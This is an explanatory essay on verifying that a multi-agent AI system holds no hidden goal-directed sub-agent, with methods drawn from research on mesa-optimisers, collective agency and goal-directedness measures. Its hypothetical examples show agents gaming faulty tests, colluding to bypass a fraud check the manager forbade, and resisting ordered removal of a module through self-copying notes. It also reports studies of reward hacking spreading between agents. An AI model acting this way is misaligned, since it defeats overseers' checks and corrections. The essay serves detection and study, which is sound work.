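# Verifying that a system of many AI agents contains no hidden goal-directed sub-agent

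## What a hidden sub-agent is and how one could arise

A decomposed system is an AI system that splits a task among several components, which run separately and exchange messages or share files. In most current systems, each component is a copy of a large language model with its own role, instructions and context (the text the model can take into account at one time). Companies use such systems to write software, look for security flaws and gather research. The whole system can be harder to oversee than its parts if some part, or some group of parts, pursues a goal that nobody intended. A designer may well not expect this, because each component has a narrow job and sees only part of the work. The verifier's job is to find out whether the system contains such a part or group.

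For example, a company might want to add subscription billing to its online shop and give the job to a manager agent, which splits it among eight worker agents. One worker changes the database, another writes the billing code and a third builds the pages that customers see. The other five write tests, review code, check security, write documentation and release finished code to the live site. Counting the manager, the system has nine components. They share a code repository, a notes file and a queue of small written assignments called tickets.

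This arrangement combines two designs from Anthropic's guide *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026). In an orchestrator-subagent system, a lead agent plans the work, hands out subtasks and combines the results, while each subagent works in its own context and returns only a summary. In an agent team, workers stay active across many assignments and build up knowledge of their own area. Anthropic warns that a lead agent can become a bottleneck, and that critical details are often lost after several handoffs through it. So the manager sees more of the billing project than any other agent, but much of what it sees is summaries.

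### Intended goals and hidden ones

A component is goal-directed if it chooses its behaviour for the effect on some goal, and so would behave differently if that effect changed. Suppose the release worker holds back a new version whenever a test fails. It may be following a fixed rule, or it may be protecting the live site. If it is protecting the site, it would release the version anyway on learning that the failed test concerned a page that no longer exists. An observer cannot tell which it is doing until somebody changes the effect of holding a version back.

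A useful effect is not by itself evidence of a goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a bottle cap. The cap keeps water in the bottle, but its designer did all the searching for a shape that would work.

A hidden sub-agent is a component, a group of components or a process running across them that pursues a goal the designers did not intend and do not know about. Most goal-directedness in a decomposed system is deliberate. For example, the company's manager agent aims to finish a billing feature and a worker may have orders to cut cloud costs, but the designers intended and know about both goals. A hidden sub-agent need not be concealing itself, and may go unnoticed because nobody has looked for it. Commercial products use the term differently, calling any worker that a lead agent starts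 a "subagent".

### Where the question came from

The problem grew out of proposals to make AI safer through decomposition. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed a form of amplification, in which many copies of a weaker agent make up a more capable system by dividing a problem among themselves. A human expert H receives a question, puts a series of subquestions to copies of an agent X, and combines the answers. Training X to predict the answers of this composite, written Amplify^H(X), gives a stronger X for the next round. Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five small algorithmic tasks, with a hand-written program in place of the expert. The hope was that X would learn the expert's goals along with the skill, but the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that the whole system would behave well just because its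 parts did.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) described advanced AI as a collection of services and argued that a system of rational agents need not itself maximise any one goal. But he listed the conditions for avoiding emergent agent-like behaviour as a topic for further study. The same year, Hubinger and colleagues raised a related worry that training a single network could produce a system with a goal its programmers had not chosen.

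Hardly anyone had a large team of capable agents to check at that time. By August 2025, several products ran multiple copies of a model on one task, including Grok 4 Heavy and Claude Research, according to Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together*. Anthropic reports that coding agents are now active in more than twice as large a share of GitHub projects as in late 2025. In Kalzumeus' *Multiagent coding is the future* (2026), a developer describes an investment firm's in-house tool that runs from two to more than a hundred Claude agents, which can talk to one another.

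Delegation to subagents has become a common product feature, even where it helps little. Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, found that on randomly drawn tasks parallel subagents raised the pass rate on hidden tests by only about 1 to 5 percentage points, at up to 3.8 times the cost of a single agent. A firm that runs a hundred agents on its own code can hardly read every message they exchange, so it needs another basis for trusting them.

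### Four routes

A hidden sub-agent could arise in at least four ways. One component may have learned a goal of its own, several components may come to act as a single agent, a pattern of messages may spread because it causes components to copy it, or the components may together carry out a program that none of them understands.

Language models can learn goals because developers train them instead of writing their behaviour line by line. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers until the model scores well on some measure. Hubinger and colleagues pointed out that the result may itself be an optimiser, a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. They call a learned optimiser a "mesa-optimizer". They distinguish the base objective, which training uses to score the model, from the mesa-objective, which the trained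 model uses to guide its search.

Their toy example is a maze. Training rewards an agent for reaching a door, and every door in training happens to be red. Two objectives then fit:

- O_base = 1 if the agent reaches a door, otherwise 0
- O_alt = 1 if the agent reaches something red, otherwise 0

Both functions give the same score in the training mazes, so we cannot tell from a high score which one the agent has learned. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, an agent that had learned O_alt would navigate just as skilfully, but to a red object instead of a door.

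The billing worker could go wrong in the same way. Suppose its training rewarded code that passed tests, and the tests in training were always right. The goals "make the feature work" and "make the tests pass" would then have earned the same reward. If the test worker later writes a test with a wrong expected value, a billing worker that wants the feature to work reports the mistake, while one that only wants the tests to pass writes code that returns the wrong value for that input.

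One such act would not prove a learned goal, since a habit from training could also produce it. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser by its internal structure, which is a stricter standard than the behavioural definition of goal-directedness above. They leave open whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent goal. They also caution that "mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole network, not a small agent inside it. In the billing team, the hidden sub-agent would therefore be the entire worker.

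Components that have no such goal may still form a collective agent, a group whose joint behaviour is well predicted by treating it as one agent with one goal. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of termites. It may be unreasonable to say that a single termite has the goal of building a mound, but that goal can predict the colony's behaviour very well. The paper also gives a hypothetical AI example, in which moderation bots on a social network are each instructed only to raise engagement or filter out unwanted posts, but together shift users' political views. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) draws a comparison with corporations, in which people form a group agent that can do more than any single member.

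Suppose the billing team's test worker is told to keep the tests fast, the review worker to keep its backlog short, and the release worker to meet its dates. Each adjusts to the others. When the manager adds a slow but important fraud check, the test worker marks it as unreliable and switches it off. The manager forbids that, and the review worker starts approving changes that bypass the check. The manager closes that gap too, and the release worker starts labeling most releases as urgent fixes, which are exempt. A single goal of keeping releases moving, whatever the checks, now predicts the three workers' behavior better than their separate instructions do.

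Hammond and colleagues knew of no collective agency among advanced AI agents when they wrote in February 2025. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another ran large shared projects in July 2026, and that some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Agents may be able to act collectively without communicating directly. In an experiment reported in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three to eight agents set prices in a simulated market, each trying to maximise its own profit. After the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. But price matching is a simple behaviour, and each agent's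 pursuit of its own profit may explain it without any group goal.

A self-copying message isn't tied to any one component. Suppose the worker that builds the customer pages writes in the notes file that the old checkout module is fragile, that nobody should remove it, and that every worker should copy the warning into its handover notes. Workers periodically restart with an empty context and read the notes first, so the warning outlasts the session that produced it. Months later the module is obsolete and the manager orders its removal. Workers that have read the warning put the job off, restore the module from a backup and repeat the warning to new workers. A fresh copy of any of these workers, without access to the notes, would delete the module when told to.

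A message and its carriers meet the definition only once the carriers adjust their behavior to bring about what the message calls for. Copying alone is not enough, since a spelling mistake can also spread through a repository. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, studied ideas that spread by getting the agents that adopt them to pass them on. In a simulated coding team of six agents, agents sometimes left their assigned task to work on the idea's project, which is closer to pursuing a goal than to copying a message. Harmful ideas spread less readily than harmless ones, and a short warning in the agents' instructions gave almost complete protection. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk real but currently limited.

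The unread program is the most speculative of the four routes. It is possible in principle because very simple operations, in the right order, can carry out any computation. Amplification is already a step in this direction, since Christiano and colleagues hoped to break a question into pieces that each depend on a few isolated facts. For example, the billing team's queue might fill with tickets from an old template. One ticket asks a worker to compare two numbers and copy the name beside the larger one into a file. Another asks for a small change to a list, and a third for a new ticket on the same pattern. Someone who traced the whole sequence would find that it generates possible changes to the billing pages, estimates the revenue from each and keeps the best. In time it settles on a page where customers cannot find the button to cancel. Every worker has done honest clerical work, and questioning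 all nine components would not reveal the goal of trapping customers in any of them, because the search is carried out through the tickets as a whole.

These routes can combine. For instance, a worker with a learned goal could write the note that spreads, and the note might survive after the company replaces the worker.

### What the verifier has to show

The verifier has to support the claim that no component, and no group of components, is a hidden sub-agent. Counting single components as groups, nine components form 2⁹ − 1 = 511 groups, and a hundred form about 1.3 × 10³⁰. These counts leave out candidates such as a spreading message or an unread program, which can stay the same while the components that carry it change. One confirmed hidden sub-agent refutes the claim, but many clean checks still leave other groups and situations unexamined. Before anyone can check the claim, someone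 has to state its scope, threshold and conditions.

The scope settles what may count as a sub-agent and where the system ends. *The subagent problem is really hard*, an essay about AI systems that might create subagents to escape limits on themselves, shows how hard this is to settle. It raises the question of whether a corporation, a virulent meme, or a thousand pieces of code on different computers that occasionally communicate would be a subagent. Its best definition is a reactive intelligence with planning abilities, but it argues that an AI would build subagents that avoid being "reactive" in whatever sense the definition used. For the billing team, a workable scope would name the nine components, the repository, the notes file and the ticket queue, and list the unintended goals that matter most, such as weakening the tests or keeping access to customer accounts.

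Any system can be described as having a goal, so a claim that no group of agents can be described that way would always be false. Hubinger and colleagues observe that even a brick has an objective of a sort, if one allows "1 if the system does what it in fact does, and 0 otherwise". The verifier therefore has to set a threshold for how much better a goal must predict a group's behaviour than a more ordinary explanation does, such as that each worker follows its instructions.

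The conditions cover the models in each role, their instructions and permissions, the kinds of task, and what the components can see of one another's work. Seeing one another's work can strongly affect how they behave. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) reports that among agents running the same model, 7% of those working alone cheated on programming problems, compared with 94% of those that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted.

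One way to write the finished claim is that, for every group or process S within the scope, every unintended goal g on the list and every condition c,

D(S, g, c) < τ

where D is an agreed measure of how much better g predicts the behaviour of S than its instructions do, and τ is the threshold. The inequality covers only the team that the verifier described. A tenth worker would raise the number of groups from 511 to 1,023, and a new model in any one role would change the conditions, so after either change the company would need a new claim and new evidence for it.

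## Testing whether a single part pursues a goal

The claim D(S, g, c) < τ is useful only if somebody can measure D. The simplest case is a single component, such as the billing worker. Its code alone may not show whether its goal is to make the feature work or to make the tests pass.

### The adaptation test

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A policy is the rule a system uses to choose an action based on what it observes. For example, a firm that sets prices to maximise profit would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

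To run such a test, an experimenter first describes the system as a set of variables, such as which way a mouse runs and whether it finds cheese. Each variable has a mechanism, the rule that sets its value given the variables that directly influence it. The mouse's policy is the mechanism that sets which way it runs. The experimenter can intervene on a variable, for instance by moving the mouse to another square once, or on a mechanism, for instance by making the floor slippery in every trial, so that the mouse can learn about the change and adjust. The adaptation test relies on changes to mechanisms because a system can't adapt to a change it has no way of knowing about.

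In the worked example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares in a row and runs left or right. There is ice on the floor, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and slips to the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability q = 0.9 and in the left-hand square otherwise. The mouse's chances of getting the cheese are therefore:

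- running right: pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70
- running left: p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = 0.075 + 0.225 = 0.30

A mouse that wants cheese runs right. If the experimenter lowers q to 0.1, the two figures swap and the mouse learns to run left. They also swap if q stays at 0.9 and p falls to 0.25, because a mouse that runs left will then probably slip to the right. A mouse with a fixed habit of running right would keep running right in both cases.

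The experimenter can then find out what the mouse wants by cutting links between variables. First, the experimenter makes the cheese arrive at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. A mouse that wants only cheese stops responding to changes in the ice, which shows that its position was just a means of getting cheese. Next, the experimenter restores that link and makes the mouse's position independent of its choice. The mouse now stops responding even to where the cheese usually is, so it must have been responding because of what its choice could achieve.

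Kenton and colleagues turn this procedure into two algorithms. Algorithm 1 takes the results of experiments on all the variables and mechanisms. For each pair, it draws an arrow from the first to the second if changing the first, with everything else held fixed, changes the second. It then uses cuts like those above to label some arrows between mechanisms as "terminal", meaning that the agent responds to something it values for its own sake. Algorithm 2 takes the labelled diagram and returns the graph of a causal game, a diagram of decisions, chance events and utilities. It marks a variable as a decision if a terminal arrow leads into its mechanism, and as a utility if one leads out of it. For the mouse, the choice of direction is a decision, the cheese is a utility and the position is a chance event. The algorithm also works out which decisions and utilities belong to the same agent, which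 matters in systems with more than one agent.

Suppose the billing worker has written code that returns a wrong value because a faulty test expects it. The verifier can make three changes, one at a time, and tell the worker about each:

1. Correct the test. If the worker now returns the right value, its code depends on what the tests accept.
2. Restore the faulty test, but have the manager accept the code whatever the tests show. If the worker still returns the wrong value, it is not passing tests just to get its work accepted.
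3. Fix the test result in advance, so that the code no longer affects it. A worker that wants the test to pass now has no reason to return the wrong value. If it carries on, it is probably repeating a habit.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their algorithms return the correct diagram under five assumptions, two of which are hard to meet with a language model. The agent must respond to every change with the best available policy, and the experimenter must be able to impose any fixed relation between a variable and its causes. A worker that misunderstood a change, or did not believe the verifier, would fail to adapt even if it had the goal. Adapting is therefore stronger evidence that a worker has the goal than failing to adapt is that it lacks the goal.

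### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

An earlier method needs only a record of what the system did. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of explanation for the record. A "device" maps inputs directly to outputs, while an "agent" picks outputs that serve a goal. If both start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | record) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

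M_g is the probability of the recorded actions under the agent explanations, averaged over the possible goals, and M_d is the corresponding average for the device explanations.

One experiment tested this in a small grid world. A device was defined as a system that reacts only to the square in front of it and its own last move, and an agent as one that heads for one of four coloured balloons, with occasional errors. A system that ran in circles for 25 steps was classified as a device, with odds of more than 100 million to one. One that went straight to the magenta balloon was classified as an agent, with odds of about 940 to one. A system that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, was also classified as an agent, because even an inefficient route to such a hard-to-reach place is hard to explain without a goal.

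The method classified a system that followed the walls as a device. None of the four goals on the list concerned walls, so the method could not have found a goal of avoiding them, even though an observer might attribute that goal to the system. A verifier who leaves a goal off the list will miss it in the same way.

Kenton and colleagues criticise the method on two grounds. First, when a system has very few possible behaviours, describing them by a goal is not much shorter than describing them by a plain rule. For example, if the release worker makes a single yes-or-no decision, "hold the version when a test fails" is about as short as "protect the live site". Second, the method uses only what the system actually did, so it may count the rock in the pipe as an agent.

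MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better than chance a goal predicts behaviour. They work out how an agent with utility function U would act at each level of skill, assuming that it is otherwise as random as possible. They then pick the level that best predicts the system's real policy π. The resulting score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is

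MEG_U(π) = max E_π[ Σ_D ( log π*(D | observations) − log(1/n_D) ) ]

The sum runs over the system's decisions D, n_D is the number of options at each decision, and the maximum is over the modelled policies π*. Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and runs towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting model also runs towards it 80% of the time, so the score is

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

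A mouse that ran at random would score 0, and one that always ran to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from where the cheese is. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make the score negative for a mouse that avoids the cheese.

That sign matters for the billing worker. Suppose it can return either the right value or the wrong value that passes the faulty test, and it returns the wrong one 80% of the time. Without signs, "make the tests pass" and "make the feature work" both score 0.19. With signs, they score 0.19 and −0.19, and the gap of nearly 0.4 could serve as D. When the tests are correct, the same code satisfies both goals, so the gap is zero no matter how many runs the verifier collects.

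Broad goals are harder to detect than narrow ones. In another grid world, MacDermott and colleagues widened the target from one square to four and scored the best policy for each version. The score for the stated goal fell because more policies succeed at an easier goal, so success is weaker evidence that a policy is aiming at it. Distant goals are less of a problem, because the verifier can sometimes test for a nearer goal instead. If the billing worker can affect next year's revenue only through the code it leaves in the repository, it must score at least as high for some goal about the code as for any goal about revenue, so the verifier can look at the code now instead of waiting a year.

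MEG can also give a high score to something that achieves an outcome by chance. If the rock's size were modelled as a decision, and only one size would block the pipe, the rock would get the top score. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a goal may predict behaviour well in familiar conditions and badly in new ones, and suggest that interventions like Kenton and colleagues' might expose this. They also object that the adaptation test gives only a yes or no, and that the result depends on which variables the modeller treats as mechanisms. For example, the test finds an agent in the mouse example only when the diagram includes mechanisms.

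The two approaches seem to work better together. A verifier could score a candidate goal, change what the component's actions lead to, and score the goal again. The main obstacle is scale, since MacDermott and colleagues tested their algorithms only in small grid worlds and warn that larger problems may require too much computation.

### Goals that fit any behaviour

A utility function that gives every outcome the same value makes every action optimal, so it is consistent with anything a system does. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) recalls this old result and adds the example of a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20°C. One can call this the thermostat's goal, just as one can assign a goal to a brick.

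MEG gives the constant utility function a score of zero, because an agent that valued all outcomes equally would have no reason to prefer any action, so the goal doesn't help predict its behaviour. Tailor-made goals are harder to exclude. A worker that always gives the same output for the same input is a perfect optimiser of "produce exactly these outputs". MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by defining goals over variables other than the system's own actions. They point out that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would tell us little. For the billing worker, the candidate goals should therefore concern variables such as test results and account permissions, not the wording of its code. The adaptation test rules out the broken thermostat more directly, because the thermostat would keep the same setting whatever that setting did to the room.

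Abel and colleagues would reply that each of these solutions adds an arbitrary rule about which goals count. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. But a verifier may not need an objective measure. Two verifiers who agree on the variables and the list of goals can check each other's results, and the company can judge whether the list covers the harms it cares about. The verifiers cannot, however, claim that the component has no unintended goal of any kind.

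### Where a part begins and ends

According to Abel and colleagues, an agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal and adapt its behaviour to that goal. They argue that each condition depends on a choice by the observer. For example, an observer could draw a learning system's boundary around a whole neural network and its random number generator, or around the network's last few layers.

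Where the verifier draws the boundary around a part can decide whether they find anything. Suppose a worker agent's notes file warns against removing the old checkout module. A verifier who includes only the model in the boundary tests the worker with empty notes and finds nothing wrong. Including the notes file as well means testing a system that may find new ways to keep the module when the manager agent blocks the old ones. Both results are correct, but a verifier who used only the narrower boundary would report that nothing was wrong with the worker.

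Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on which variables the modeller includes. If the modeller leaves out a decision, the algorithms may label its effects as decisions instead. For example, if a diagram omitted the writing of the note, the algorithms could attribute the decision to the workers that read it. Abel and colleagues suggest that one might choose the frame in which treating a system as an agent best predicts or explains its behaviour. A more cautious verifier would test several boundaries, such as the model alone, the model with its notes, and the model with its notes and tools, which would require running every experiment several times.

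The result also depends on whether the system being tested includes the process that produced it. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a thermostat. If somebody rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the existing thermostat would not adapt, so it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about most policies that come from reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it. Developers usually freeze a model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, before they put it to work. The frozen policy generally fails the test on its own but passes when its training is included.

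Language models are a partial exception, because they can read about a change and act on it while their weights stay fixed. The verifier can therefore test the billing worker without retraining it. If a version retrained on correct tests wrote correct code, that would show what the training process rewards, but not what goal the current worker pursues. The two can differ, as in the maze example of Hubinger and colleagues. A frozen worker that fails to adapt can still do damage by repeating learned behavior, so this failure does not show that it is safe.

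### Mistakes and preferences

If a component is an ordinary program, reading its code can sometimes show whether it has a goal of its own faster than experiments can. Suppose the release worker is a script that copies the customer database before every release. If the only goal in its code is "new version released", and its list of plans includes copying the database because the programmer wrongly believed that this helps, the copy is a mistake. But if the goal in the code is "new version released and copy exists", the worker has a preference of its own, even though it behaves the same way.

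How a program uses a variable is better evidence of a goal than the variable's name, since a programmer can call anything a goal. If a loop keeps trying plans until some condition holds, that condition is probably the goal. The verifier also needs to read the code that calls the worker. The company may want the worker's copies as backups without having stated this in the worker's code. If a monitoring program penalizes unnecessary steps, the copying is waste. If reviewers have already examined the copying and kept it, it probably serves the system's wider purpose. Sometimes nothing elsewhere in the system helps answer the question, and several readings may then be equally valid.

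This approach is most useful for the scripts that connect the workers, because a language model has no list of goals that the verifier can read. Searching a model's internals for a hidden objective requires other methods.

### Measurements in language models

A component may fail to pursue a goal because it lacks the ability. To separate ability from effort, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as

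GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀)

R is the model's average result, R₀ is the result of acting at random, and R_c is the result the model would get by making full use of its abilities. R_c is estimated from how well the model does on each subtask alone. Suppose random choices produce a tower 15 cm high, and a model measures blocks well enough to build one of 18 cm. If it actually builds one of 17 cm, its score is (17 − 15)/(18 − 15) = 2/3.

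"Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models" tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, using simulated blocks. In one task the model had to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but every measurement contained a random error. All the models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but then measured each one only once before going ahead. Most models fell short of a full goal-directedness score on at least some tasks, and telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests the score reflects something stable about each model.

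Those models are far behind the ones available in late 2026, so the method is more useful to a verifier than the scores. But the method measures only how well a model pursues the goal in its prompt. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may also have trained a model to keep its answers short, which could compete with careful stacking. A low score could therefore mean that a component is making little effort or putting its effort into something else.

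Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) came closer to the adaptation test in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B find its way through grids to a target square. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the target, did not significantly change its performance. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key in every run. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model picked up the key in only 17% of runs. We would expect this drop if the key was mainly a means of reaching the target.

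The remaining 17% is harder to interpret. Without the door, three quarters of the model's wrong moves were towards the key. In a grid with two equally short routes, it picked up a useless key on one of them in 67% of runs, and it reached the target slightly less often than without a key (71% against 76%). A verifier could explain this by either an unintended goal of collecting keys or a learned association between keys and progress. Arghal and colleagues argue that behaviour alone is not enough, partly because a system with a misaligned goal might behave well when that served the goal. They therefore also examined the model's internal activity, and found that its moves broadly matched a rough internal map of the grid.

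A verifier could also ask the component how motivated it is to do a task. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) has models rate their own motivation before and after a task, and compares the ratings with their performance, their effort and their choices between pairs of tasks. Models may not be able to report their motivation accurately, and a component with a hidden goal might not try to. Its choices between tasks are probably more useful to a verifier, because they reveal a preference without relying on the component's description of it.

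### What the verifier writes down

Before testing the billing worker, the verifier has to fix four things in writing:

- The boundary. For example, the test might cover the model with its current weights, its instructions, its tools and the notes file.
- The candidate goals. Each should refer to something that the verifier can measure outside the worker's own output, such as "the tests pass, whether or not the feature works" or "the worker keeps its access to customer accounts".
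- The interventions. The plan should list each change to what the worker's actions lead to, how the worker will find out about it, and how the verifier will check that it has understood.
- The threshold. The verifier might decide that an unintended goal counts if its score beats that of the assigned goal by 0.1 per decision over 200 runs.

The order matters because a verifier who has seen the results can nearly always find a goal that fits them, or a threshold that the worker passes. The plan should also say what happens when a test does not work as intended. For instance, if the worker did not understand that the test result was fixed in advance, the verifier should record that test as inconclusive and run it again.

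## Testing whether several parts act as one agent

Running the single-component tests on all nine members of the billing team would cover only 9 of the 511 groups. The other 502 groups each contain at least two components, and a group can pursue a goal that none of its members has. But not every group has a goal. In some groups, the members' combined views are inconsistent, and the simplest examples come from voting.

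### Groups with inconsistent views

List and Pettit (2004), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, describe a court of three judges who must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant's behaviour breached it, and not otherwise. The judges vote as follows:

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
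| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge's views are consistent, but the majority's are not. Two of the three judges think there was a valid contract and two think there was a breach, yet two think the defendant is not liable. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

The problem can also arise without a legal rule. *Paradoxes*, an online introduction to the subject, gives the example of a panel of climate experts. One third believe that emissions are above some threshold, that emissions above it will cause two degrees of warming, and therefore that the warming will happen. Another third believe only that emissions are above the threshold, and the last third believe only that emissions above it would cause the warming. A majority accepts each premise, but a majority also rejects the conclusion.

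Preferences can fail to add up too. Suppose three of the billing workers vote on what the team should do next:

- test worker: bug fixes, then new features, then documentation
- review worker: new features, then documentation, then bug fixes
- release worker: documentation, then bug fixes, then new features

A majority prefers bug fixes to new features, a majority prefers new features to documentation, and a majority prefers documentation to bug fixes. A utility function u for the group would need

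u(fixes) > u(features) > u(documentation) > u(fixes)

which is impossible, because no number is greater than itself. List and Pettit describe the same pattern, which economists call Condorcet's paradox.

With preferences like these, the result depends on the order of the votes. If the team first chooses between fixes and features, and then between the winner and documentation, documentation wins. If it starts with features against documentation, fixes win. A manager agent that sets the order could get any of the three results. So if a group with circular preferences keeps making consistent choices, the verifier should check who sets the order of the votes.

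Other methods share this problem with majority voting. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of ranking three or more options can always produce a consistent group ranking if it also meets four conditions. The method must accept any combination of individual rankings, follow unanimous preferences, rank each pair of options using only the members' rankings of that pair, and not let one member dictate the result. List and Pettit proved a similar theorem for judgments, in which the method must accept whatever consistent views its members hold, treat all members equally, and decide every proposition by the same rule, using only the votes on that proposition.

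These theorems show that a group can lack a consistent set of goals, not that it usually does. Members that rank the options the same way will produce a consistent group ranking, and copies of one language model may well agree. A group can also stay consistent by giving up one of the theorems' conditions. For example, the court could vote only on the contract and the breach, then work out liability from the results. The verifier therefore has to check whether a group has a goal, and cannot assume it does just because its members do.

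### Drexler's argument and its critics

Drexler argued that a collection of AI services need not act as a single agent, partly because there is no standard way to combine several agents' utilities into one. Rational agents that interact can also reach a result that they would all like to change. Some services work against each other by design, as when one proposes a plan and another criticises it. A user can also consult one agent or its competitor, which would be impossible if the two were one agent.

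Drexler also pointed out that a system can be rational without having ambitious goals. A program that does nothing meets the usual conditions for rationality, and so does one that acts only once. A translation program could draw on vast knowledge and still only turn one text into another. If it is a fixed function, it cannot negotiate with other programs or adapt its behaviour to serve their purposes, so he thought developers could prevent collusion.

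He considered the unintended emergence of harmful agent behaviour in such systems a real concern, because evolution had produced powerful agents from simpler ones. He also expected harmful interactions between services to be common enough that researchers would become familiar with them.

Ngo (2019) argued in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into a system that can compete with a unified agent. Many tasks do not split neatly. For example, to write his comments, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and update it as he went, and he did not see how separate services could share that work. Developers could let training decide how to divide a task, but then nobody would know what each part does. Ngo argued that if such parts counted as services, the lobes of a human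 brain would too.

Ngo also worried about the service that assigns work to all the others. It would need broad knowledge and the ability to carry out long plans, and if it had a goal, it could use the other services to achieve it. A company has little reason to keep a chief executive who can no longer improve on an AI system's advice, and it may then give the combined system a goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous.

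Today's agent teams don't exactly match what either Drexler or Ngo described. Companies split work into roles, as Drexler expected, but they often fill each role with a copy of the same general-purpose model. The billing workers can read one another's messages, negotiate and adapt, so Drexler's point about fixed functions applies only to the scripts that connect them. The manager agent resembles Ngo's overseer, although its job is much smaller.

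Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues defend a newer version of Drexler's approach in *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*. They want developers to build systems from agents with deliberately limited abilities, permissions and computing resources. They accept that a highly capable coordinator with unrestricted access to information and tools would recreate the single powerful agent at a higher level. Among other remedies, they propose giving coordinators narrow mandates, having several coordinators check one another, and leaving safety-critical decisions to humans. The billing company could, for instance, let the manager assign tickets but not release code. That would limit what the manager could do with a hidden goal, but it would not stop the test, review and release workers from adjusting to one another until they behaved like one agent.

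### Comparing two descriptions of a group

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes a way to decide when a group is one agent. The test is how well treating the group as a single agent predicts its behaviour, so the members do not need a leader, a shared plan or even the same goals.

The method compares a detailed model of the system, which contains the individual components, to a simple model that replaces the group with a single agent. The simple model is a causal abstraction of the detailed one if it makes the same predictions, including about what happens when somebody changes the system.

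Both models are causal games, with variables and mechanisms like those in the adaptation test for a single component. Mechanisms can respond to one another. For example, if the release worker becomes stricter, the review worker may change its policy.

A component is an agent with utility function U if, whatever the other mechanisms are, it adopts a policy that a rational agent with that utility function could choose. Jørgensen and colleagues mainly use "best response" rationality, where a rational policy has the highest expected utility given what everything else in the system is doing. Any component would pass this test with a constant utility function, so they define a non-trivial agent as one that responds differently to the same inputs under at least two settings of the other mechanisms.

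To connect the two models, the verifier has to make three translations:

1. **Variables.** Each variable in the simple model stands for one or more variables in the detailed model. No detailed variable can belong to two simple ones, but the simple model can leave some out. For the billing team, the test worker's list of active checks, the review worker's approvals and the release worker's labels could together become one decision about which checks new code must pass.
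2. **Values.** A rule called τ turns detailed values into simple ones. If the test worker has switched off the fraud check, or the release worker has labelled the code as an urgent fix, τ records the fraud check as skipped.
3. **Interventions.** A rule called ω turns changes to the detailed mechanisms into changes to the simple ones. Making the fraud check take 40 minutes instead of two might become an increase in the cost of running it.

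The models match if, for every intervention y that ω covers,

P(τ(V) after y) = P*(V* after ω(y))

V stands for the detailed variables, V* for the simple ones, and P and P* for the probabilities in the two models. On the left, the verifier changes the detailed system, lets it settle and summarises the result. On the right, the verifier translates the change into the simple model, then lets that model settle. Both procedures must give the same probabilities, including when the verifier changes nothing. If the detailed system could settle in more than one way, the simple model must have the same set of possible results.

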